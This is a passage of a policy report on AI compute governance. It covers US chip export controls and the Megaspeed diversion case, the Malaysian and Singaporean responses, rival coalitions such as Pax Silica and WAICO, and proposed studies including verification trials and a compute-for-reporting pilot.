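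The department also listed a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* cites an unnamed source who said the subsidiary had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity. Alibaba says the subsidiary never diverted chips. A listing is an official judgement of risk, not a finding of guilt, and NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that prosecutors had charged nobody at that point.

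Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had seen no documents showing that data centre tenants had re-exported the chips. This is weak evidence that they had not, because Malaysia had not been collecting the relevant records. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament on 1 December, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked Washington for a list of Nvidia chip buyers. Singapore, which had opened its own investigation in early 2025, complained that it had received little help from the United States.

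Each government therefore had access to different evidence. American investigators could ask Nvidia for its sales records, Singapore could examine customs declarations, and Malaysia had authority over the sites. A shared chip registry would combine this evidence, which would be useful whether or not Megaspeed broke the law. The registry would have to track where chips end up rather than who pays for them, because the two can differ. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* cites 2025 figures in which Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1% of the chips.

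### How Malaysia and Singapore responded

Malaysia had business at stake with both China and the United States. Its companies do not need a licence to import AI chips, and its data centres do not have to disclose their users. Industry sources in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. But data centres and cloud projects made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), and the United States was the largest foreign investor, well ahead of China.

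Malaysia's government chose to comply. It had required permits for re-exporting American AI chips since July 2025, after smuggling allegations. In November 2026 it told data centres not to host or serve the companies on the new blacklist. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports an interview in which Amir Hamzah Azizan, the second finance minister, said "We will comply". It also cites an estimate by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, that the curbs could cut economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case. Growth was 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026, so even this loss would be bearable, while losing American chips altogether could be much more serious.

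Malaysia also plans a law under which data centres would declare their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. This is close to the first two duties of a compute regime, a chip registry and reports on large data centres. But Johari has since said that the duty will cover only chips under American export controls (The Straits Times, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, 2026), so a cluster of Huawei chips would not appear in the records. That may satisfy Washington, which is concerned with where American chips go, but a regime meant to address dangerous training runs would need to count every kind of AI chip.

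It is hard to credit the new rule alone for the disclosure duty, because Johari announced the duty on 12 November, four days before BIS published the rule. By then the scandal was in the news and the Malaysian government was expecting American controls. This looks like the pattern Miller found for nuclear sanctions, in which the threat works before anyone imposes the penalty. But the government could equally have been protecting its reputation with investors.

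Singapore offered something closer to inspection. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the government knew how advanced chips were deployed in the country and could help American officials check, according to Head Topics. The government had already helped with the check on Megaspeed in June 2025. Such checks mainly establish whether chips are where they should be, and nobody has asked Singapore to let foreign officials see what its data centres are training.

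### Security and industry

The security case for the controls starts from the harm hostile governments could do with advanced AI. In the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that advanced models could help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It added that exporting chips carries some risk of theft or diversion even when the buyer is a trusted company in an allied country. On this view, renting chips to China defeats the purpose of refusing to sell them. Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted by Fudan University, opposed H200 sales on similar grounds. He argued that BIS cannot easily verify how a rival uses the chips, and that the sales could help China's armed forces as well as its AI industry.

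Industry argues that controls cost American companies sales and push customers towards rivals. Oracle, which had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, campaigned against the Diffusion Rule. Supporters of exports add that foreign developers who use American chips also get used to American software, and that cutting China off altogether gives its chipmakers a guaranteed market. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that President Trump defended sales of less advanced chips on the day of the remote-access rule, saying, "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing."

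Evidence supports both cases. High server prices in China suggest that the controls restrict supply, but the scale of smuggling and renting shows how much gets around them. China has also responded much as industry warned, by favouring its own chips, although it might have done so without any controls.

Neither side is asking for safety rules in return for chips, which is the more important problem for a compute regime. Security advocates want fewer chips sold, and the industry wants fewer conditions on sales. The exemptions for American companies have pleased part of the industry, but they make it harder to persuade a host state that the conditions are about risk. In Malaysia, for example, a local company needs a licence for the same chips that an American company can install without one.

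### Would chips buy safety rules?

So far the United States has used access to chips to obtain investment from the UAE, the removal of some Chinese equipment, promises to prevent diversion, and help with checking where chips are. No one has tested whether it could also obtain limits on training or inspections of what a data centre is doing, because the only draft that came close to including such terms was dropped before any buyer could respond.

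Malaysia's response gives some reason for optimism about the lighter duties. Its government chose to comply with the remote-access rule even though the rule puts a large part of the country's data centre business at risk. A registry or a report on large clusters would drive away far fewer customers, so a regime could ask Malaysia for less than Washington already does. But Malaysia gave way to the country that supplies the chips and invests the most. A new international agency would have the same leverage only if the supplier states used theirs on its behalf.

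A government can replace Huawei equipment and turn away a Chinese tenant, but it cannot take back secrets that inspectors learn by examining workloads. The UAE's willingness to pay is therefore poor evidence that it would open its data centres to inspectors.

Frequent policy changes may also have made later offers less believable. Between January 2025 and November 2026, Washington announced worldwide caps, dropped them, loosened sales to China, drafted and withdrew a global licensing system, upgraded the UAE and restricted five other countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that building a data centre in the UAE takes 22 months, so one approved on the day the Diffusion Rule was published would have opened in the week of the remote-access rule.

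Nobody has measured how much this has reduced trust. Malaysia and Singapore are still cooperating, but perhaps because they have no other supplier of comparable size, so their cooperation is weak evidence of trust. The loss would be easier to see if a second supplier appeared, or if Washington asked a government for a commitment it could not reverse.

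## Field evidence: rival AI coalitions and the United Nations

A compute regime would need many governments to accept shared rules, whereas an export licence is a bargain between one government and one seller. Since December 2025, governments have had several chances to join an international body or sign a declaration on AI. The United States and China each lead a coalition, and the United Nations runs a forum for all its members. None of these is a compute regime, but their records are evidence of which offers attract signatures and how much governments will promise in return.

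| Body or text | Members | Duties | Benefits offered | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration (December 2025) | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | None binding | Joint projects; an effort to give "trusted partners" access to AI technology | Washington's trust; a draft letter would exclude members of rival bodies |
| AI Opportunity Statement (June 2026) | 35 | None binding; support for rules that favour innovation | Plans for joint research, investment and wider access to compute | None stated |
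| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | 10 | Shared aim of protecting AI technology and infrastructure | Working groups and coordinated security | All signatories take part in Pax Silica |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | 29 founders, 38 by August 2026 | Annual dues | Training, technical cooperation and a vote | Open to any state that its Council approves |
| UN Global Dialogue (first held July 2026) | All UN members | None | A hearing, and advice from a scientific panel | None |
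| Finnish and Norwegian call (September 2026) | At least 20 countries | None; support for exploring a new institution | Access to expertise and trusted evaluation | None stated |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | 6 countries and 10 companies | Outside testing "where appropriate"; alerts about serious incidents | Other signatories' alerts | None stated |

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its declaration at the start. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from an American technology think tank, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. Germany, the Netherlands, the European Union and Kazakhstan were among those that joined in June.

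Pax Silica includes four of the five supplier states that Belfield's chip bargain would need. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists the fifth, Taiwan, as a guest. The group could make chip exports depend on safety rules, but its declaration contains no such condition.

*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by the Australian Department of Industry, lists the signatories' intentions. They want to cooperate on investment security and on enforcing their own technology controls. They also "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. Singapore's government called the declaration non-binding in the *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025).

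At a second summit in June 2026, 35 governments signed the AI Opportunity Statement. Its text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, endorses "pro-innovation regulation" and plans for joint research, cross-border investment and new data centres. The statement is meant to make AI easier to build and mentions no risk that would justify a limit, though a government that signed it could still run a chip registry.

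The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 is more about security. The United States signed it with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to the text reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories want to protect technology whose theft or illicit transfer would help hostile actors, as well as infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and computer networks. The signatories also plan working groups, and Mint, citing the Financial Times, reports that they will draw up a joint list of technologies that need more protection.

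That list could help a compute regime, because members of a chip registry must also agree on which chips count. But the declaration is meant to keep technology away from outsiders and does not limit what the signatories do with their own chips.

The number of signatories falls from 35 to 25 to 10 as the texts move from shared hopes to protecting technology. This is weak evidence that heavier commitments attract fewer states. The San Francisco text was only three weeks old in early December, and Mint had expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign soon.

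### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica began. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed at the end of that month, bringing the total to 37. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* also lists 37 signatories by name. ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) put the total at 38 in August.

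SESEC's list includes 13 African countries, along with Brazil, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Malaysia. No major Western democracy has joined. A Chinese research centre estimates that the members have nearly half the world's territory and population. Their share of compute is much smaller, because China's share is small and Malaysia is one of the few other members with large data centres.

Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO is based on a treaty. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, examined the treaty's articles.

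- Any state may apply, and the Council, on which all members sit, approves applications. There is no test of values or political system.
- Members pay annual dues on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which has a special class for the least developed countries.
- The Council needs two-thirds of members present and tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, two-thirds of those voting can decide.
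- A member can leave on at least a year's notice.
- The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

These voting rules give ordinary members more formal power than Scher and colleagues' draft superintelligence treaty would. With 38 members, a meeting needs 26 of them. If all 26 voted, 18 votes would carry a decision, so China could be outvoted. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would be enough in an organisation of 29, but a meeting would need 20 members, and two-thirds of 20 rounds up to 14.

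Magliveras sees a risk that WAICO will start with three members and stay small. That would matter less for WAICO than for a compute regime, because a country can benefit from a training course even if few others take part. A cap on AI training runs would be pointless with three members, unless they were the countries whose runs most needed limiting. China's legislature has since ratified the agreement, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), which reports on a Foreign Ministry briefing in November.

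### What China offers

AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* reports that President Xi Jinping's government offered developing countries 5,000 AI training and research places over five years at the conference after the signing. It also offered to open cooperation centres for regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and to deploy a Chinese weather-prediction system in thirty countries.

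The training offer is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or about eight for each of the 118 countries outside the main discussions on AI governance. At that rate, a country could train the 20 staff assumed earlier for a small public cluster in two and a half years, but it would still need the cluster. According to ChinaTechNews, the figure of 5,000 comes from state media and nobody has confirmed it independently.

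China's more valuable offer is probably its open-weight models. ChinaTechNews cites data showing more than three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months. But governments can download Qwen without joining WAICO, so the free models give them a reason to think well of China, not to join. Reuters reports in *US to tell dozens of partner countries to pick sides*, published by Prothom Alo, that Beijing is considering restricting overseas access to some of its leading models. If it exempted WAICO members, access would become a benefit of joining.

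### Compute in the founding texts

The American-led texts mention compute only as something to build, share or protect. The Pax Silica Declaration includes "compute and semiconductors" in a list of fields for partnership, and the AI Opportunity Statement has a plan to "expand access to AI compute". Neither specifies an amount, a date or a recipient, which makes them as vague as the nuclear treaty's promises of peaceful technology.

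Magliveras's list of WAICO's purposes and functions does not include any duties concerning compute either. One function is to match supply and demand among members, which might help a member get Chinese chips or cloud services, though it would presumably have to pay for them. Another is to align members' technical standards and governance rules, which could in theory lead to common rules for data centres.

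WAICO would still be poorly suited to a cap on training, because Article 3 limits it to civilian AI. A government could exceed the cap in a military programme without breaking the organisation's rules. Intrusive verification also fits poorly with China's broader doctrine. According to a Chinese position paper from July 2026, quoted by ChinaTechNews, countries "should respect each other's digital sovereignty". Foreign inspectors in data centres would be hard to reconcile with a strict reading of that principle.

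The American position is no more favourable. At a summit in India in February 2026, the US delegation rejected global governance of AI in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, presented the initiative as an alternative to projects such as the UN's Global Digital Compact, according to the Polish outlet XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. He complained that digital sovereignty can lead countries to invest in wasteful duplicates. The two governments therefore mean different things by sovereignty, but both use the word to resist rules made elsewhere.

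### Kazakhstan joins both sides

In June 2026 Kazakhstan became the first country in Central Asia to sign the Pax Silica Declaration. It has large reserves of the critical minerals that the coalition wants to source outside China. On 16 July Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The next day President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

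Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups when Reuters described the American response in August. The State Department had drafted a letter to warn the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they could not combine the American coalition with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with the coalition's. The draft included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." It did not name China or WAICO, and the department had not sent it by mid-August.

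An American official told Reuters that a country can hardly be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision. The security argument for this is reasonable, because Pax Silica members need to know that any information they share about smuggling routes or weak points in their supply chains will not reach Beijing. Reuters also describes a broader aim of denying China resources in the race to build advanced AI. Because of that aim, the United States values Kazakhstan's minerals and is irritated that the country belongs to both groups.

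At a Foreign Ministry briefing in November, Beijing objected to dividing countries along ideological lines and to "closed, exclusive groupings", according to VOA. WAICO is formally more open, since any state may apply and no rule prevents members from joining other bodies. But China gives up little by keeping it open while its main rivals do not want to join. SESEC questions whether the organisation will become genuinely pluralist or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards.

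The strength of the threat in the draft letter depends on the value of the benefits it would take away. Pax Silica members get access to shared investment opportunities, and signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement get mostly a symbolic partnership. The United States could also lose some of the minerals it wants if it expelled Kazakhstan. The letter would probably work better as a warning to countries that have joined only Pax Silica. The threat would be far stronger if Washington tied it to chip licences, but the draft, as Reuters describes it, does not.

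### Does rivalry help smaller states?

In the ten-state example, a rival supplier made a conditional offer easier to refuse. Competition between two sponsors should therefore let smaller states demand more and accept lighter duties.

Some evidence fits this prediction. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped India's chip imports, whereas Pax Silica treats India as a partner. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that the new partnership had no licensing requirements yet, and interpreted Pax Silica partly as a way to contain Chinese technology. Kazakhstan has dealt with both sides without any publicly known loss. But Washington dropped the Diffusion Rule for every country, so rivalry does not fully explain India's better position.

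Malaysia's experience is less encouraging for smaller states. The country was a founding member of WAICO in July 2026, but when the United States tightened its chip rules four months later, the Malaysian government promised to comply. Membership of the Chinese organisation gave Malaysia little protection against American pressure because it did not provide another source of chips. A host state therefore gains much less from rivalry between coalitions than from rivalry between suppliers.

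States also differ in what they can offer. Kazakhstan has minerals, the UAE has capital and energy, and India has a large market. Lesotho or Togo can offer little except a signature. A sponsor that wants a long membership list may value that signature, but can probably get it with a few training places. Competition may therefore improve terms mainly for states that already had some leverage.

It is harder to tell whether rivalry is why members' duties are light. If it were the main cause, bodies outside the rivalry should require more, but the UN Global Dialogue requires nothing of its participants. Governments may prefer not to bind themselves while AI is changing quickly. Rivalry could still stop duties from growing later, because a sponsor that started to demand inspections would risk losing members to the rival coalition.

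### What compute-poor governments ask for

Poorer governments' own strategies and the texts they sign are the clearest evidence of what they want. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored 15 AI governance bodies and texts. They added one point each for emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, or half a point where the emphasis was weaker, and subtracted the scores for rights and safety. The African Union's continental AI strategy scored +1.5 and the European Union's AI Act −2. The African strategy also got the highest mark for closing the gap between rich and poor countries.

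Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they scored WAICO from its proposed design, before the agreement existed. Their scale also treats safety as the opposite of development. Kenya and South Africa apparently want both, since they are members of WAICO and also endorsed the September call for control of frontier models.

Their requests are mostly practical. According to AI Central, the countries that WAICO hopes to attract think of AI governance in terms of access to compute, models that work in many languages, and uses in healthcare and farming. WAICO's first priority is training and technical cooperation. Kenya and South Africa endorsed a call for every region to have scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC, the telecommunications body for former Soviet states,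 similarly welcomed rules that consider countries still building their digital capacity.

They also want to take part in decisions. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". WAICO offers members a vote, while the Pax Silica texts contain no voting rules. This may help explain why more poor countries have joined the Chinese body than Pax Silica, although many of them also depend on China for trade and loans.

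The sources show which subjects matter to compute-poor governments, but not which matter most or what terms those governments would accept. No government in these sources has said how many chips it wants, or whether it would open a data centre to inspectors to get them.

### The United Nations and the September call

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance alongside its scientific panel on AI. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. It has the widest membership and the least power of any forum discussed here. Magliveras points out that these initiatives cannot produce binding rules, and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

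The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway went further in September with "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They urged UN members to explore creating an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". According to Asianet Newsable (2026), the president of the European Commission and leaders or senior officials from at least 18 other countries endorsed the call.

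This text comes closer than any other in this record to endorsing a compute regime. Its supporters include members of both coalitions. Kenya and South Africa belong to WAICO; the Netherlands, Singapore and the UAE belong to Pax Silica; and Kazakhstan belongs to both. The Dutch endorsement matters because of the country's place in the chip supply chain. The UAE and Singapore host data centres that an institution might want to inspect, so their support is more informative than that of a country with nothing to inspect.

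So far, the signatories support only exploring an institution, and none has offered to open a site or pay for inspectors. Asianet Newsable names neither the United States nor China among the supporters. The call also refers to thresholds of capability rather than compute. To measure capability, inspectors need to test the model itself, which could make verification more intrusive than under a chip registry, and possible only after the risky training has happened.

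At a conference in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", Arab News reported. That is fast by the standards of international bodies. Even with both superpowers' support, the International Atomic Energy Agency took more than three years to go from President Eisenhower's speech in 1953 to its founding in 1957. Guterres's term will end well before the deadline, so a successor will have to press governments to meet it.

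Governments could meet the deadline with a statement of principles, since Guterres asked for a "principles-based" framework. Independent oversight is a more ambitious demand, and agreement on who would carry it out would be a better sign of progress than agreement on principles.

### The Paris Call and the talks in Shenzhen

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to have models tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

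Unusually, three leading American firms signed international commitments that their own government did not accept. Companies hold much of the information a compute regime would need, and they can start sharing it without a treaty. But they can also stop whenever sharing becomes inconvenient, and the phrase "where appropriate" in the commitments lets them decide when outsiders may test a model.

The United States and China have dealt with each other mostly outside these bodies. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents. VOA reported in mid-November that the channel was not yet operating. Before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent expected the two sides to work on ways to warn each other about safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced systems.

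After the meeting, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, in the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to another VOA report.

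The talks produced no announced limit on training, no arrangement for inspecting data centres and no agreed terms for selling chips, but they kept the subject on the two leaders' agenda. A working incident channel would also be useful because it could help the two governments trace the cause of an attack. It is much easier to agree on than a cap because neither side has to reveal where its chips are or how they are used.

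### How much quick signatures reveal

WAICO gained at least eight members in its first month, and Pax Silica more than tripled its membership in eight months. Governments are willing to join international bodies on AI when membership requires little of them, but this doesn't show that they would join a compute regime. A state may have signed for the training, for good relations with Washington or Beijing, or to avoid being left out, and it could do so without deciding how much outside control it would accept.

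The record is equally weak evidence that states would refuse. No international body has asked its members to report all their AI chips, admit inspectors or limit a training run, so no member has had the chance to refuse. Malaysia took the strongest steps towards reporting, under pressure from a supplier, and no coalition had asked it to.

The San Francisco working groups may provide the first small test of whether governments would join a chip registry. If the ten governments agree on a list of protected technologies, they will have to decide whether to tell one another when listed chips change hands. If a government resisted sharing those records, that would be stronger evidence of its willingness to join a registry than its signature on the declaration.

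## A programme of studies for designing the incentives

No government has yet had to say what it would require in return for reporting AI chips or admitting inspectors, so a negotiator drafting an offer today would have to guess. Better studies could reduce the guesswork, and several groups have already listed the questions to study.

### What the existing agendas leave open

Two of the research directions that Sastry and colleagues list bear directly on participation: which rules drive AI work to laxer countries, and whether countries caught between the great powers can avoid taking sides. They also want pilot studies before governments use new controls on a large scale. Heim and colleagues call for research on how to win broad international support for oversight of cloud firms.

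On benefit sharing, Dennis and colleagues ask which benefits suit both givers and receivers, which conditions limit the risks without undermining the receivers' sovereignty, and what assurances the leading states and companies can credibly offer. They would put these questions to an international forum, possibly the UN Global Dialogue. Such a forum would be useful for hearing what governments want, but it is a poor place to learn the least they would accept.

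The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* divides an international regime into seven building blocks: red lines, safety standards, technical cooperation, emergency response, benefit sharing, compliance mechanisms and institutions. It lists no existing initiative on compliance or emergency response. It also says that many countries behind the frontier are likely to join only if they receive a share of AI's benefits.

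These agendas consist mostly of questions, without the data or methods to answer them. Six studies could answer some of them.

### What membership costs and offers each state

A designer needs three numbers for each state: the yearly cost of compliance (C), the yearly value of access to chips (V), and the share of that value the state could get without joining (s). Leaving safety aside, joining pays if

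V(1 − s) > C.

Suppose that access is worth $30 million a year to each of two states, and compliance costs each $5 million a year. A state that could get 60% of that value elsewhere gains $7 million a year by joining, while one that could get 90% loses $2 million. The regime could offset the second state's loss by paying it $2 million a year, or by policing diversion until the state could get only about 83% of the value elsewhere.

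Economists could begin with 20 to 30 states, including all the large hosts, and use chip rents, customs records, licence delays and data centre plans. To measure compliance costs, they could ask regulators to fill in a mock registry return and time the work. The sample should include poor countries because, as the World Internet Conference points out, standards written by rich countries raise compliance costs for latecomers. A regional development bank would be a suitable sponsor, because buyers might suspect a supplier government of choosing figures that suited its own offer.

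If most compute-poor states turned out to have good outside options, designers should offer them money or training instead of permission to buy chips. But the estimates could give false confidence. In the example, if researchers know only that s lies between 70% and 90%, joining could be worth anything from a gain of $4 million to a loss of $2 million. Rents also change quickly, and the secrets that an inspection might expose have no market price.

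### A database of offers, including the failures

Existing treaty datasets record whether a treaty offered aid, but not whether a particular state, such as India, had received any by the time it joined. A better database would have one entry for each offer to each state, recording the amount, the date, the conditions, the state's alternatives, whether the state joined and complied, and whether the giver paid.

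The entries would have to include refusals and negotiations that collapsed, which ratification records leave out. A university team could start with about 30 treaties that restrict trade in some good, using conference records, archives and the accounts of aid funds. Language models could do the first reading. Two people should then code a sample independently, to see how often they disagree.

Evidence on when to deliver aid could change a compute regime's design. If studies found that states joined sooner, and complied no worse, when part of the aid arrived before ratification, the regime should deliver some chip-hours before states ratify.

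The database would not remove the selection problem, because sponsors make their largest offers to the most reluctant states. It could also miss offers made in secret. The United States privately promised to withdraw its missiles from Turkey to help end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a researcher relying on the public record at the time would not have found that offer.

### A coalition model tested on the bodies of 2026

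An economist and a political scientist could extend the ten-state example in a few months into a model of real states of unequal size. The model would use values from the country estimates and include two suppliers that each choose their own conditions. It would predict which states join Pax Silica, WAICO, both or neither.

Membership lists provide the main test. Guey and colleagues also score AI bodies on how formal and how open they are, which would help to show whether states join because of the sponsor or because the duties are light. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has finer measures of participation, such as whether a country takes part in joint evaluations of AI models. Countries differ enough to make the test worthwhile. In an index cited by the World Internet Conference, only six of 40 countries had signed all five of the main AI safety declarations.

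The coalition model should outperform a simple rule based on military alliances and trade with China. High accuracy alone would prove little, since Pax Silica has about 25 members and a model that predicted no UN member would join would be right about 87% of the time. The coalition model should also predict new members before they sign, including some that journalists don't already expect to join.

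If dependence on imported chips did not improve the predictions, sponsors should probably recruit states through alliances rather than by offering chips. An improvement would be harder to interpret, because a model could predict the membership of these undemanding bodies perfectly and still fail to predict who would join a registry.

### Choice experiments with officials

Researchers have already shown that senior officials will take part in experiments. Crawfurd, Hares and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Education Policy Preferences*, surveyed more than 900 education officials in 35 developing countries. Aid donors increasingly agreed that basic learning in primary schools should come first, but the officials on average prioritised vocational skills. Compute donors could be just as wrong about what recipients want.

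For a compute regime, officials would choose between packages that differ in what the state receives (chips, rented compute or cash), what it must do (keep a registry, admit inspectors or accept a cap) and who judges compliance. Who judges compliance may matter more than designers expect. Vivalt, Coville and Kc found in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* that policymakers would accept a programme with a five-point smaller effect on school enrolment if a local expert recommended it. If officials had a similar preference for local inspectors, a regional inspectorate might persuade more states than extra chips would.

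International meetings are the obvious place to recruit officials. Nicoli and Lappe (2025), in *European Green Industrial Policy at a Crossroads?*, sent people who had attended a policy conference in Brussels a six-minute survey that asked them to make three choices in each experiment. Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti (2025), in *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute*, had 191 respondents. If 191 officials made three choices each, the margin of error for a feature with two versions would be about six percentage points. Researchers could detect a difference between one half of the officials and the other only if it were at least about 12 points. Such a survey could establish whether officials prefer chips to cash, but probably not whether African and Asian officials differ.

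Other people at the meeting are poor substitutes for government delegates. Linköping University (2026) describes a survey of participants in the UN climate talks in which government delegates and non-state participants disagreed about who should have influence. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* took an experiment run on real negotiators, repeated it with 113 business students playing delegates, and noted that national agendas influenced the students less. Students could still help to test the questionnaire.

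Officials would answer a university working with a regional organisation more frankly than they would a supplier government. As with voters, their ranking of the packages would be more reliable than the smallest offer they seem willing to accept.

### A verification trial in a willing host state

The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (September 2026) suggests that Australia could host trials of verification methods. The country has 160 data centres and no frontier developers to favour, and it hosts 21 stations of the network that monitors for nuclear tests. Its government could support voluntary pilots in which data centres install monitoring equipment and admit researchers. The essay concedes that Beijing would not see an American ally as neutral. A second trial in Malaysia, a WAICO member, would therefore be useful.

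The trial could compare methods at different stages of development. Ansari considers inspections usable now. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a newer method, in which a device takes a digital fingerprint of all the data passing between a data centre and the internet. If inspectors ask, the owner has to show that its declared work matches those fingerprints. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, from features built into chips to whistleblower programmes, but find that many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested.

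The test should be blind. One team would run ordinary work in most weeks and hide a large training run in others, while inspectors tried to tell which weeks were which. False alarms matter as much as missed runs. If ten sites in 1,000 are cheating, a method that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of honest sites would flag nine or ten cheating sites and about 50 honest ones. Only about one flag in six would be correct, so a flag from such a method should lead to a closer look, not a penalty.

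A third team should receive the inspectors' records and try to work out the customers' secrets from them. The trial would then measure both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements, reassurance and security. If no method met both, negotiators would have to settle for a registry or, as Scher and colleagues propose, make owners switch off the chips that inspectors cannot verify. Idle chips would be expensive for a host state, so it would want more in return.

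A volunteer is likely to be more cooperative than a state with something to hide, and Australia has few of the secrets that the United States and China most want to protect. Those two countries would therefore eventually have to take part themselves. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has American and Chinese contributors, recommends research on verification that both countries can trust.

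### A pilot that exchanges compute for reporting

The most direct study would offer governments actual compute. A sponsor could choose 60 states with little compute and draw lots to pick 30. Each of the 30 could have 20 rented B200 chips for a year if it registered its AI chips and let auditors check a sample. At the August 2026 rental price, this would cost about $1.1 million per state, or $33 million if all 30 accepted. Renting 1,000 chips for each of the 30 states would cost about $1.6 billion in total. An existing capacity fund could run the pilot, since a fund that cannot serve every state at once has a fair reason to draw lots.

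Success would justify building the regime's first stage around giving states compute in exchange for reporting. Failure would be less informative, because states that refuse 20 chips might accept 1,000. The larger difficulty is that there are so few states to study.

Suppose that 30% of states join without the offer and 60% join with it. If the experiment could be repeated many times, the gap between the groups would vary by chance, with a standard error of

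√(0.3 × 0.7/30 + 0.6 × 0.4/30) ≈ 0.12.

A gap is statistically significant in a standard test only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 24 percentage points here. The true gap of 30 points is 2.45 standard errors, so the measured gap would exceed that threshold about 69% of the time.

| Share joining with the offer, if 30% join without it | Chance that a 60-state pilot detects the effect | States needed for an 80% chance |
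|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | About 80 |
| 50% | 37% | About 180 |
| 40% | 13% | About 700 |

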